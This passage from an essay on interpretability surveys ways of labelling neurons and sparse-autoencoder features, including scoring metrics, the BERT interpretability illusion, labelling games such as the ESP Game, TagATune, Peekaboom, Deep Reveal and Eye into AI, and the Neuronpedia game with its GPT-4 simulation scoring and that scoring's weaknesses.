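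Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, AUPRC and IoU passed both the missing labels and extra labels tests. IoU was the score that identified the right label in the "pet" example. Recall failed the extra labels test for every neuron, because doubling a label's matches never lowered it. Precision failed the missing labels test.

The researchers also scored labels for neurons whose function they already knew, many of them in the final layer, where each neuron stands for one of the network's answers. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation had the highest result, 0.88, while recall had 0.67. Final-layer neurons are unusually clear, so a score that does well on them could still do badly on less clear features. The researchers describe their two checks as a minimum requirement.

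Most of the failures occur because features activate rarely. When a neuron activates on more than a tenth of all inputs, every score except recall can detect a label that is too broad, but SAE features activate far less often. The results were nearly the same when the researchers used real broader categories instead of random extra matches.

A popular way to save effort, computing correlation on a sample that is half top-activating and half random inputs, also failed. In the cat example, 25 top examples and 25 random images would include only two or three animals that are not cats. The correlation for "animal" would be about 0.9 instead of 0.30, because cats make up half of this sample but only 1% of the full set.

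### One neuron with several meanings

Top examples also depend on the collection they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They read the ten sentences from each source that most activated a given neuron.

For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. An annotator who saw only one source could have confidently written a label that was wrong for the other two.

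The team then tested how common this is. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of directions that the researchers had picked at random, but for only 14% of the random sets of sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and it looked at whole sentences in one layer of an old model. The effect may well differ in size for SAE features.

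The researchers give three causes. First, each source covers only a narrow part of the language, and BERT represents sentences from different sources quite differently. Second, BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in almost any direction tend to have something in common. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators differed greatly in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set of sentences.

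The result for random directions seems to conflict with *Network Dissection*. When Bau and colleagues replaced an image network's neurons with random mixtures of them, the number of distinct concepts their program could match fell by 80%. Images and text may differ here, but the tests also differed. The program penalised labels that were too broad, while someone reading ten sentences only has to notice something they share.

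Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. This mostly takes computer time, though annotators also have more to read. Annotators should see the activations as well as the sentences, because the top examples from one dataset are often weak by the standards of another. When the researchers compared the ten highest activations from two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases.

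### What else to show, and what it costs

The simplest addition is a set of random inputs. They show how often a label matches inputs in general, and researchers already know how often the feature activates, so precision follows from

precision = recall × share of inputs that activate the feature / share of inputs that match the label

If raters say "animal" fits 10% of random images and the feature activates on 1%, then at most 10% of animal images activate the feature, so the label's precision cannot be above 10%. Calculating the precision from these rates also requires the label's recall, which must be estimated from a fair sample of all activating inputs, not just the strongest.

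Random inputs work well for exposing labels that are far too broad. In the cat example, 32 random images give a 95% chance of including at least one animal that isn't a cat. MILAN's workers needed about two seconds per image, including the time to write, so viewing these images would add about a minute. Finer distinctions take much longer to check. If ten of the 10,000 images show a lynx, an annotator would need to view about 2,600 random images to have the same chance of seeing one, and that would take almost an hour and a half.

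A near miss is an input that resembles the top examples but doesn't activate the feature, such as the lynx. A few near misses can show in seconds whether a label is too broad, which thousands of random images might not. Using them shifts work from annotators to the organiser, who has to search for similar inputs, run them through the network and keep those with low activations. For text, the organiser could replace "Golden Gate Bridge" with the name of another bridge and see whether the activation disappears. Near misses only test distinctions that the organiser thought of or the search program found. They are also not a representative sample of inputs, so the share that a label gets wrong is not an estimate of its precision.

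Adding weakly activating examples takes the organiser almost no effort, because the activations are already on file, but it makes more work for annotators. Zimmermann and colleagues' results suggest that people will make many more mistakes with these examples, so each feature will need more answers. Some weak activations may also be interference that no label can explain. A sensible compromise is to ask for two labels, one for the strongest examples and one for the whole range. An annotator could then write "Golden Gate Bridge" for the first and "famous landmarks" for the second.

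Annotators can learn even more by testing their own inputs. Someone who suspects that neuron 221 responds to questions about songs could try the same question without a song title, and then a song title without a question. The organiser has to keep the model running and return each result quickly, and an annotator may spend several minutes on one feature. The tests can also be biased, because people tend to try inputs they expect the feature to respond to. If a feature responds to all pets, someone who believes in the label "dog" and types only sentences about dogs will see a response every time. Oikarinen and colleagues found that automatic tests that generate new inputs from a label have the same weakness and favour labels that are too narrow. The interface could counter this by requiring annotators to include some inputs they expect the feature not to respond to.

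People other than a label's writer should check it on inputs the writer did not see. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this because a label may fit only the examples it was based on.

For the 10,000 chosen features in the earlier estimate, a workable plan for images would give each writer 30 examples: 15 top ones, 10 weaker ones and 5 near misses. Five other people would then each judge the label on 30 new images. At two seconds per image, the writing would take about 170 hours and the checking about 830. A 40-word passage of text takes about ten seconds to read, so using text would raise the total from 1,000 hours to 5,000. The seven Zooniverse projects received 18,500 hours each on average in their first 180 days, so a project of average popularity could manage this, but the smallest could not.

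## Turning the labelling task into a game

Labelling and checking even 10,000 features would take volunteers at least 1,000 hours, and most would probably not come back after their first day. A game might hold their attention longer. It can also include a way to check answers while people play, even when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2000s, Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues designed three sets of game rules that do this for pictures and sounds.

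### Output agreement: the ESP Game

In the ESP Game, two strangers see the same picture and score points when both type the same word. The game pairs them at random and gives them no way to communicate. Von Ahn and Dabbish point out in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* that the partners share only the picture, so the easiest way to match is to type something about it, although nobody asks them to describe it. In their example, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", the other types "handbag" and then "purse", and "purse" becomes a label for the picture. A pair has two and a half minutes to agree on up to 15 pictures.

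Pairs often agree first on very general words, such as "man", so the game makes each agreed word taboo for later pairs who see that picture. An organiser can also require several pairs to agree before accepting a word, though the version that went online in August 2003 required only one. When too few people are online, the game pairs a player with a recording of an earlier player's guesses, which would suit a project with a small group of regular players. von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that 5,000 people playing without a break could label every image in Google's index in 31 days. That is 3.7 million hours of play, nearly four times as long as it would take to label 60 million features at one minute each.

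Matching works badly when the right answer is unusual. Suppose a fraction p of players would think of a certain word for a picture. Two random partners will both think of it with probability p². Take the neuron from *Network Dissection* that the program labelled "crosswalk" and people labelled "horizontal lines". If 60% of players think of "crosswalk" and 5% think of "horizontal lines", then both partners have "crosswalk" in mind 36% of the time and "horizontal lines" 0.25% of the time. The better label is 12 times rarer among players but 144 times rarer among pairs that could agree on it. A player who notices the lines also has a reason to keep quiet about them, since "crosswalk" is more likely to score. ("Horizontal lines" would not even fit into the ESP Game, which limited guesses to 13 characters.)

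Taboo words would eventually rule out "crosswalk", but the next pairs of players might try "road", "stripes" and "street". This variety is useful for an image search engine, but for a feature it produces a list of things that appear in the examples, and someone still has to work out which one explains the activations. Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023) also reject agreement between players as a check for this kind of work in *Eye into AI*, because the work calls for thoughtful and creative interpretations.

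### Input agreement: TagATune

TagATune is a game for describing music and other sounds. Law and von Ahn report in *Input-Agreement* that players of the prototype, which used the ESP rules, skipped a clip instead of describing it 36% of the time. Partners often typed different words for the same thing, such as "cars on a street" and "traffic". Apart from luck, the only strategy that worked was to type the most general words possible, such as "music".

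Law and von Ahn then changed the rules so that each player hears a clip of about 30 seconds, which may or may not be the same as their partner's. Both players type descriptions, read their partner's and vote on whether they are hearing the same thing. They score only if both votes are right. A computer can mark the votes because it selected the clips, and the descriptions don't have to match word for word. A player who writes a misleading description also loses points. The scoring only works if the partners cooperate, since players in a competitive version would gain by misleading each other.

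In the first seven months, 14,224 people played 439,760 rounds. When both players voted in time, both were right in 80% of rounds, compared with the 25% expected if they had guessed independently. Players skipped only 0.5% of rounds, but this rate isn't strictly comparable with the prototype's, because the prototype contained no music and about two thirds of the new game's clips were music. However, the game chose clips at random, so at least a third of rounds included a sound that wasn't music. Even if players skipped only those rounds, they skipped at most about 1.5% of them. The new rules therefore probably account for most of the drop in skipping.

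The most frequent tags include "same", "diff", "yes" and "no", which suggests that players also used the text box to talk to each other. "No vocals" and "no voice" are also common. Negative tags like these would be useful for labelling features because they show where a concept does not apply.

An organiser could apply the same rules to features. Each of two players would read passages that strongly activate a feature, and the pair would decide whether they had the same feature. They should get different passages even when the feature is the same, because otherwise one player could quote a phrase and the other would recognise it.

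The choice of features to pair would matter even more. If one player has a feature for recipes and the other has one for computer code, the words "food" and "code" are enough to win. Law and von Ahn expect players to need more specific descriptions when two songs are similar, so they added a bonus round in which players pick the odd one out of three clips, partly to learn which clips are hard to tell apart. For SAE features, a computer can find similar pairs by comparing the features' directions. If two players can tell a code feature from the one most similar to it, they have written the kind of label that an SAE with hundreds of code features needs.

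However, the vote may not penalize labels that are too broad. Two players who both describe a dog feature as "animals" will correctly vote "same", and they lose nothing for the broad label unless the game sometimes pairs the dog feature with one for cats or horses.

Players of TagATune have also judged machine-written labels. In *Evaluation of Algorithms Using Games*, Law, West and colleagues used the game to compare five music-tagging programs by having players judge a set of tags as a whole. A feature-labelling game could test explanations from language models in much the same way, and judging explanations would take players less effort than writing them.

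### Revealing and guessing: Peekaboom

The labels from the ESP Game identify what is in a picture but not where it is. Peekaboom collects the locations. One player, Boom, has a picture and a word and uncovers parts of the picture for a partner, Peek, who sees only those parts and tries to guess the word. A computer can check the guess because it supplied the word. A correct guess is evidence that Boom uncovered something relevant, but not necessarily the object itself, since a saddle may be enough for someone to guess "horse".

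In a version for features, one player would write an explanation, and a partner who saw only that text would guess which of several new inputs activate the feature. A computer could mark every guess against the recorded activations. An unusual explanation would pass as long as it led to correct guesses. "Horizontal lines" would score higher than "crosswalk" if the new inputs included window blinds that activate the feature. This check measures what researchers want from an explanation much more closely than agreement between two writers does.

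It has two costs. Each explanation needs a second person, and a wrong guess may be the guesser's fault rather than the writer's. Several guessers per explanation would reduce the second problem but increase the first. (In Neuronpedia's game, which the next section covers, a language model did the guessing.)

### Deep Reveal

In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) used a guessing game called Deep Reveal to label the parts of a photograph that an image classifier responds to. They trained the classifier, a VGG-16 (a 2014 design), on ten classes, including churches, parachutes and tench (a fish). They then chose five photographs from each class that it had classified correctly.

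Each neuron in this network produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with one number for each part of the photograph. The researchers looked at the last nine layers of this kind. For each photograph and layer, a program estimated how much each feature map contributed to the network's answer and discarded the least important ones. It then grouped maps that highlight similar regions and averaged each group:

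A = (w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂ + … + wₖ·Aₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here A₁ to Aₖ are the feature maps in the group, and w₁ to wₖ are their estimated contributions. Bianchi and colleagues call the result a cluster map. The 50 photographs produced 1,954 cluster maps, or about four per layer for each photograph.

A player sees only the region of a photograph that a cluster map highlights. De Santis and Bianchi explain in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability of CNN-based Image Classification* that the rest is hidden because people who can see the whole picture may, for example, write "soccer field" instead of "grass" when the map highlights grass.

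The player guesses the photograph's class from a random selection of the ten classes. An unsure player can enlarge the visible region up to five times, but loses points each time. After guessing, the player types the features that helped. The researchers offered no ready-made labels, since players might choose things from a list that they had not noticed in the image. They also added a leaderboard, and used some test images to identify unreliable players.

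A program then cleaned up the answers. It removed the class name from each label, because "ear of the dog" and "dog paws" could otherwise look like the same answer. It used a language model to group labels with similar meanings, and named each group after its most central word. Some synonyms still slipped through, including "cross" and "crucifix". Finally, it gave each label a score:

score = number of times players gave the label − 0.1 × number of hints those players used

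If a label came only from players who guessed the wrong class, the program divided its score by four. Suppose three players write "steeple" after using no hints, one hint and two hints, and at least one of them guesses correctly. The label scores 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. If two players write "sky" after five hints each and both guess wrong, that label scores (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25.

The game had 210 participants, most of them computer engineering students. To give every map even one answer, they had to play more than nine rounds each on average. They rated the game's usability at 80.9 out of 100, between good and excellent on the standard scale. The workload score was 38.1 out of 100, where lower is better, which Bianchi and colleagues consider somewhat high. Many players found some images far harder than others, and some players didn't know the names of the things they saw.

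The most serious problem is that players name whatever identifies the class, which may not be what the map highlights. One cluster map of a church photograph mainly covers the sky, but its labels include "steeple" and "cross". Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge this error and attribute it to players trying to guess the class. They hid the rest of the photograph to keep players from thinking about its subject, but guessing the class requires players to think about it.

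The hints and the scoring probably make this worse. A patch of sky could belong to a church or a parachute, so players have to enlarge it until they see something more distinctive. When they type what helped them, they are describing the larger region. Players who answer "sky" are also more likely to have guessed wrong, and then their label may lose three quarters of its score. The program also merges cluster maps in the same layer if they share a top label. If one map shows the sky and another the steeple, and both are labelled "steeple", the sky disappears from the final diagram.

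A simple remedy would be to ask "What do you see here?" before the guess. Another player could then check the label by marking it on the full photograph. If the first player had labelled a piece of sky "steeple", the second would mark the steeple instead, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

Each of Deep Reveal's labels also applies to only one photograph. The program forms new groups of neurons for every photograph, so people can't learn from a label what a particular neuron responds to in general. Bianchi and colleagues suggest attaching labels to individual neurons in future, so that people would have to label each neuron only once.

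Even so, the combined labels can reveal something about the network. One of the most important labels for the tench was "person", perhaps because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The researchers checked the top five tench labels with a separate method, which uses example images of a concept to test whether that concept affects the network's answer, and found that all five did. This supports the claim that these concepts matter for the class, but it can't show whether players attached each label to the right region.

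The researchers also asked 165 people to rate the finished diagrams and three standard methods. The diagrams scored 5.82 out of 7 for informativeness, compared with 5.02 for the best standard method. Informativeness was the only quality on which the diagrams scored significantly higher than all three methods. However, a wrong label can seem just as informative as a correct one.

### Eye into AI

Eye into AI is a game for testing methods of explaining why a classifier gave a certain answer. Its format has a lot in common with Deep Reveal, but it doesn't produce names for features. Morrison and colleagues tested three methods, all of which present the explanation as a picture. Grad-CAM and LIME highlight the parts of a photograph that contributed most to the answer. Feature visualisation creates synthetic images that strongly activate the most relevant neurons, like those in Borowski and colleagues'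 experiments. The classifier was again GoogLeNet, and the 39 photographs were all ones it had classified correctly.

Players take two roles. As an explainer, a player chooses a photograph and sees ten hints from one method, its five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked, in random order. The player picks the four that would best help someone else guess what the photograph shows. As a guesser, the player gets one hint every ten seconds, up to four, and tries to name the subject as early as possible. The hints are the method's best in one guesser round and random in another. Guessers who still don't know the answer get the category and then a multiple-choice question, for fewer points.

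Fifty people played through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each played one game per method, with these results:

| Method | Explainers' picks that came from the method's top five | Guessers right after one hint | Guessers right within four hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86% | 54% | 80% |
| LIME | 68.5% | 36% | 68% |
| Feature visualisation | 59% | 6% | 20% |

An explainer picking at random would take half of the hints from the top five, so the result for feature visualisation is only slightly better than chance. One player said the hints for a strawberry looked like colourful paintings of animals.

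After one hint, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME. Both were much better than random regions, with which only 6% to 8% of players succeeded. After four hints, the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was no longer significant. By then, players could see roughly 40% of the photograph, and about half succeeded even with random regions. The first hint is therefore a better test of the two methods, because later success depends largely on how much of the photograph is visible.

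With feature visualisation, ten of the 50 players named the subject, compared with one of 50 for random synthetic images. Morrison and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.09), but their test covered all six conditions at once. Testing these two counts alone gives p ≈ 0.01, so feature visualisation probably helped a little. Players also made 4.8 guesses per round with it, compared with 2.2 for Grad-CAM. The researchers take the large number of guesses as a sign that such games can collect plenty of data, but people mostly guess again because they were wrong.

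People may still be able to understand what the neurons do, despite these results. Borowski and colleagues' participants usually predicted activations correctly after studying such synthetic images. Predicting an activation differs from naming an object because a neuron may respond only to a texture or a small part of the object.

The study also lacked the check that makes Peekaboom work, because no guesser saw the hints that an explainer had chosen. The game's forerunner, *Getting Playful with Explainable AI* (2020), presented a multi-player design, but Morrison and colleagues had not yet implemented play between people. They therefore could not tell whether the hints helped, and could only compare the explainers' choices with the method's own ranking. They also used no photographs that the network had misclassified, although people most need an explanation when the network is wrong.

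Other proposals are further from feature labelling. Bianchi and colleagues describe EXP-Crowd, in which one player asks closed questions to work out what is in a hidden picture, while the other answers and outlines the features that come up. This records the features people use to recognise things, which may differ from those a network uses. A 2020 proposal would have the public audit algorithms through online games while producing training data for developers.

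### Do game elements improve the data?

Testing whether a game improves labels requires giving the same features to two groups, one with the game and one with a plain form. Neither Deep Reveal's developers nor Morrison and colleagues did this. Bianchi and colleagues cite a review for the claim that games increase people's effort and so improve their labels, but they collected no labels without the game to test it. Morrison and colleagues cite research by Andreas Lieberoth for the claim that people persist longer when an activity looks like a game. Persistence is valuable when a few regulars do most of the labelling, but it doesn't make individual answers more accurate.

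In ListenGame, players chose the best and worst descriptions of a music clip from six options. According to *User-Centered Design of a Social Game to Tag Music*, a program that learned from these answers tagged music about as accurately as one that learned from an expensive survey. This is a good result for the game, though it suggests that the game's data were only as useful as the survey's. It is also weak evidence that individual answers were accurate, since a program that learns from many tags can tolerate some wrong ones.

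von Ahn and Dabbish compared labels from the ESP Game with those of people whom they had asked to describe the pictures. They conclude that players do enter useful descriptions, even though the game never requires it. Their aim was to show that the labels make sense, which is a lower bar than showing that the game improves them.

An experiment by Xiaotian Lu and colleagues (2021) resembled Eye into AI but left out most of the game. Crowd workers saw a small part of an image and then gradually more of it until they could guess what it showed. De Santis and Bianchi report that Grad-CAM had the best result there too. This agreement gives no sign that the game changed the outcome, but it is only weak evidence because Grad-CAM was the only method both studies tested.

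There is better evidence that a game's rules matter. Players of TagATune skipped far fewer turns under the second set of rules, and adding music probably explains little of the drop. The skip rate measures whether people are willing to answer, which is only part of data quality.

Enjoyment is also hard to measure. In Morrison and colleagues' survey, 70% of players wanted to keep playing, but each had been paid $1.60 for a session of about 12 minutes, and the better-scoring half received another dollar. Unpaid players of TagATune played four games on average, or roughly 12 minutes, while one person played for 420 hours. A popular game can therefore end up with a small core of regulars, like other volunteer projects.

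Points can make labels worse if players earn them for something other than accurate labelling. In Deep Reveal, players earn more by guessing the class with few hints, so someone who types a careless label afterwards loses no points. An organiser should make accurate labels the best way to score, and then compare the game with a plain form. If 70% of labels from the form are accurate, about 300 labels from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80% in the game, provided they come from many different people. At half a minute per label, as in MILAN's dataset, writing all 600 would take about five hours.

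## Scoring players' explanations automatically: the Neuronpedia game

A game that rewards accurate labels needs a way to measure accuracy while people play. In May 2023, researchers at OpenAI published a way to do this for neurons in language models. They gave GPT-4 a written explanation of a neuron, asked it to guess the neuron's activations and scored the explanation by how closely the guesses matched the real activations. That summer, Johnny Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia, a public game based on this score. It was probably the largest attempt so far to have players label a language model's neurons.

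### How the game worked

Lin had left a startup and wanted to do something useful for AI safety. William Saunders, one of the OpenAI researchers, advised him informally. Lin started with a reference site for GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model from OpenAI, and turned the site into a game within about three weeks.

The game showed one neuron at a time as a "puzzle", with its top-activating texts as "clues". The player could vote for an existing explanation, write a new one or skip the neuron. Lin had loaded the site with OpenAI's data, so players usually had a machine-written explanation to vote for. (OpenAI released explanations for GPT-2 small on 5 July 2023, according to a README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.) When a player submitted an explanation, the site scored it and compared the score with the highest so far. An advanced mode let players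 type their own text and see how strongly the neuron responded.

Lin called the project "Geoguessr for AI", after a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken. He hoped that millions of people would play it daily, like a crossword, and that some of them would go on to work on AI safety.

The version for the general public was a role-playing game with pixel graphics, levels, potions and leaderboards. Players wrote explanations in Explain Mode and checked them in Dig Mode. Checking earned them "Bones", a currency they could spend on hats for their character or its pet. Lin wanted these checks to count towards an explanation's score, but he hadn't had time to connect the two modes by the public release. Players would also have had to wait for others to check their explanations, so the instant score still came only from a language model.

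By then, players had written more than 3,000 explanations and verified over 2,000, but had cast only about 500 votes, far too few to rank the explanations.

### The simulation score

The score comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 307,200 neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method in three steps:

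1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. The researchers used the top 20 of 50,000 texts.
2. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads only the explanation and a set of texts. It guesses the neuron's activation at each token.
3. A computer compares the guesses with the real activations.

In the Neuronpedia game, the player took over the first step. GPT-4 still did the guessing, and a computer still did the marking.

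The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations and the simulator's guesses, over all tokens of all the texts together. The formula is from the earlier comparison of "cat" and "animal", with the simulator's guess at each token in place of the label's 1 or 0. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and Neuronpedia displayed 0.33 as 33. Neuronpedia published the game's scorer, and its README contains a small example with the texts "the quick brown fox" and "spotted leopard sprints at". The table shows the example's activations and two sets of invented guesses on a scale from 0 to 10.

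| | the | quick | brown | fox | spotted | leopard | sprints | at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Guess from "fast animals" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Guess from "animals" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With these guesses, "fast animals" scores 0.97. "Animals" scores 0.75, because the simulator misses "quick" and "sprints". It doesn't matter that the guesses go up to 9 while the real activations stop at 2.5, since multiplying every guess by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. (When Neuronpedia ran the real simulator on "fast animals", the score was 0.89.)

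A high correlation doesn't prove that the explanation captures what matters for the network's output. Bills and colleagues therefore also tried a more demanding test, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's guesses while the network was running, and measured how much its predictions changed:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with the simulator's guesses / average change with a constant)

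The constant is the neuron's mean activation. The score is 1 if the guesses leave the network's predictions unchanged and 0 if they are no better than the constant. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation instead. Atkinson and Feucht report that it was a reasonable proxy. Neuronpedia used only the correlation.

GPT-4's explanations usually scored badly too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.33%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. For neurons in one layer, the average score was 0.147, even though the scoring texts included the texts that activated the neuron most. A player with a low score could therefore have written a bad explanation or been given one of the many neurons that no short text describes well.

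It is also unclear how much of such a score comes from the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. For each neuron, OpenAI's files list five top-activating texts, then random ones. A rule that reads no explanation and simply predicts activity throughout the first five texts and none in the rest scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because Chen chose the rule after looking at the data and the rule exploits the order of the texts. Still, an explanation can hardly deserve much credit for a score that a rule can beat without reading it. This rule would not have worked in the game, whose scorer used no random texts, but leaving them out caused a different problem.

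### How people did in OpenAI's experiments

Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write explanations as a human baseline. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that GPT-4 did worse than people. It gives no figure for the gap, so it is hard to tell whether the human advantage would justify the cost of the labour.

This was encouraging for a game in which people compete with GPT-4. If the contractors' explanations went through the same simulator, as the context suggests, people could win even when a language model scored their work. However, contractors paid to follow written instructions may take more care than someone playing on a phone.

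The researchers used other contractors' judgements to help test the score itself, because they worried that an explanation might help the simulator in a way that made no sense to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred explanations with higher scores, which makes this less likely. But they also note that the simulator was not yet as good as a human. A person's explanation could therefore lose points because GPT-4 misread it.

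OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations scored higher when it thought of possible counterexamples, saw how the neuron responded to them and revised its explanation. Players could do the same in Neuronpedia's advanced mode, for example by typing "cat" without a colour or "she" outside a longer word. This was probably the most useful part of the interface for writing accurate explanations, but new players saw the simple mode first.

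### The cost of a score

At launch, each score cost about $0.24 in OpenAI fees, which Lin paid himself. He therefore limited each player to three new explanations a day, and later raised the limit to ten. The scorer's README gives a slightly higher cost of $0.30 for the standard 20 texts of 64 tokens each. At these prices, scoring 10,000 explanations cost roughly $2,400 to $3,000.

MILAN's crowd workers, by comparison, earned 8 cents per description, a third of what Lin paid for GPT-4 to score one. The automatic scoring gave players immediate feedback, without which there wouldn't have been much of a game. But although the players worked for free, one who used all ten attempts cost Lin $2.40 a day.

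The limit affected the most enthusiastic players first. One wrote that it took effect just as they were getting into the game, and another reached a daily limit after about 20 puzzles. Because a small group of regulars does most of the work in volunteer projects, a cap on daily contributions can greatly reduce their output.

One player offered to continue without automatic scores and rely on votes. This would have removed the cost per answer, but the site had too few votes to replace the score. Lin considered letting players save extra explanations as drafts. A cheaper compromise might have been to test every explanation on three or four texts and pay for a full score only if it did well.

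### Where the score fails

The game often scored explanations that were too broad above more precise ones. Lin gave the example of a neuron whose top texts contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", with the highest activation on "cat". The best explanation is "'cat' with a colour before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher.

This happens largely because Neuronpedia used the 20 texts that activated the neuron most, and in all of them a colour comes before "cat". None includes "cat" without a colour, where the neuron would not activate, so the explanation "the word 'cat'" leads to perfect guesses. The better explanation also mentions colours, and this extra information can lower its score if the simulator guesses some activation on "blue" as well.

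A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose each text has 64 tokens and mentions one cat, and the neuron's activation is 1 on "cat" after a colour and 0 elsewhere. The simulator guesses 1 on every "cat" when given the explanation "the word 'cat'". When given the better explanation, it guesses 1 only on a "cat" that follows a colour, but also guesses 0.5 on the colour words. The next table gives the scores for three sets of texts.

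| Explanation | Top 20 texts only | Plus 20 random texts without cats | Plus 20 texts with a cat but no colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "cat" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "Cat" with a colour before it | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Neuronpedia proposed one improvement, which was to use ten top texts and ten random ones. This would not have helped in the cat example, because few random texts mention a cat. Only near misses, in this case texts that mention cats without colours, ranked the explanations correctly.

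The README lists three real neurons with similar problems. For one, the explanation "the words 'chapter' and 'on'" got the highest score, 33, ahead of an explanation about the structure of written media. For another, "the word 'time'" scored highest, although the texts were about spending a portion of one's time. The third neuron responds to "she" only as part of "shelled", which GPT-2 splits into smaller tokens. GPT-4's explanation, "female pronouns and related phrases", got the top score, while a player's much better explanation scored lower.

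In the last case, GPT-4 made a mistake both as the writer and as the simulator. It treated the token "she", which was part of a longer word, as a pronoun, and then, given an explanation about pronouns, predicted activity on "she". When the same model writes and scores explanations, it can repeat its error in the scoring, and a person who reads the whole word gets no credit for it.

EleutherAI, a research group that also works on automated labelling, describes the same weakness with a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" has high recall but low precision, and the group considers simulation scoring biased towards recall. OpenAI's original version, which mixed top and random texts, had the problem too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons respond to all texts that fit GPT-4's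 explanation and to no others. Even the explanations with the highest simulation scores had an average F1 of only 0.56. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 if both are perfect.)

Another weakness was that the game showed players a neuron's strongest activations and then scored their explanations on the 20 strongest, so at least some of the test texts were ones they had just read. A player could score well by listing the highlighted words, even if the list would have been useless on new texts.

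Some players objected to the scoring in comments on Neuronpedia. One complained that "the correct answer got a very low ranking", another pointed to "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and a third thought that the winner had succeeded by overgeneralising. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so these remarks don't show how often the score was wrong, but they suggest that the scoring annoyed some of the careful players the project most needed.

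Lin had three ideas for a better scorer. He could train a model specially for scoring, and thought he had collected enough explanations for this. He could use the checks from Dig Mode. Or, as a player suggested, he could let people write explanations as search patterns, such as any colour followed by "cat". A computer can apply a search pattern exactly and at almost no cost, so there would be no simulator to misread it. This would suit the many neurons that respond to particular words, but not a neuron for plot summaries, say. None of the three was ready when the game opened to the public. (EleutherAI and others have since developed cheaper scoring methods, which a later section covers.)

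### What players objected to

Neurons in GPT-2 small are often polysemantic, which made them bad puzzles. One commenter on Neuronpedia called a neuron "a polysemantic mess", and several others gave up on finding a pattern. Lin first advised players to connect the meanings with "or", as in "the letter c in a word or names of towns near Berlin", but saw that such explanations become unwieldy when a neuron has four or five meanings, and that people could resubmit the same list in a different order. Separate explanations for each meaning would avoid these problems but require players to vote for more than one.

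Lin later added about 3,000 less polysemantic directions found by sparse autoencoders. About 800 of them activated only weakly, and he lacked the computing power to produce better ones. The game had started with the wrong unit, which Lin had listed as a possible reason for failure when he launched it.

Players earned a point for skipping a neuron. Lin did this on purpose, because players who could earn points only by voting might vote for a bad explanation. One player objected that it made points feel meaningless. A bigger problem was that the site did not record why players skipped. They might have done so because the neuron had too many meanings, because no existing explanation fitted, or because they were bored. Lin agreed that players needed another option for neurons that have too many meanings or seem to do nothing. A separate button for each reason would have recorded why players skipped.

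Players also worried about bias from seeing earlier answers. The site displayed existing explanations next to the clues, and one player avoided looking at them until he had formed his own opinion. He suggested hiding them until the player clicks. Lin acknowledged the risk of confirmation bias but said he displayed them to avoid near-duplicates, which would clutter the list and split votes. For example, if 35 people vote for "banana", 25 for "bananas" and 40 for "cherry", "cherry" wins even though 60 people voted for a banana explanation.

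Lin's concern was valid, but hiding the answers first and merging duplicates afterwards would have dealt with both problems. He considered doing this, with GPT-4 detecting the duplicates. The bias is harmful because agreement is strong evidence only when people reach it independently. If ten players see GPT-4's "female pronouns" and vote for it, their votes may reflect little more than one plausible suggestion. The early interface made this worse because a single click on an explanation cast a vote and moved on to the next neuron. At least two players voted by accident, and Lin added a warning.

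Another player came across several erotic passages. Half of the texts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to those OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Lin wanted to leave out neurons with explicit texts, but nearly every neuron had some text with a word on his list. He instead let players hide individual texts, and left this filter off by default to keep explanations accurate. An annotator who turns it on sees different evidence from those who don't, and for a neuron that responds to swearing, the filter would hide the texts that explain it. A project for schools would have to accept this loss of evidence or choose its neurons in advance.

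The first version also made visitors sign in through GitHub, a site for programmers, after one puzzle, and discarded the answer they had just given. One visitor left at that point, and others warned that non-programmers would not have a GitHub account. The public version also accepted email, Apple and Google accounts.

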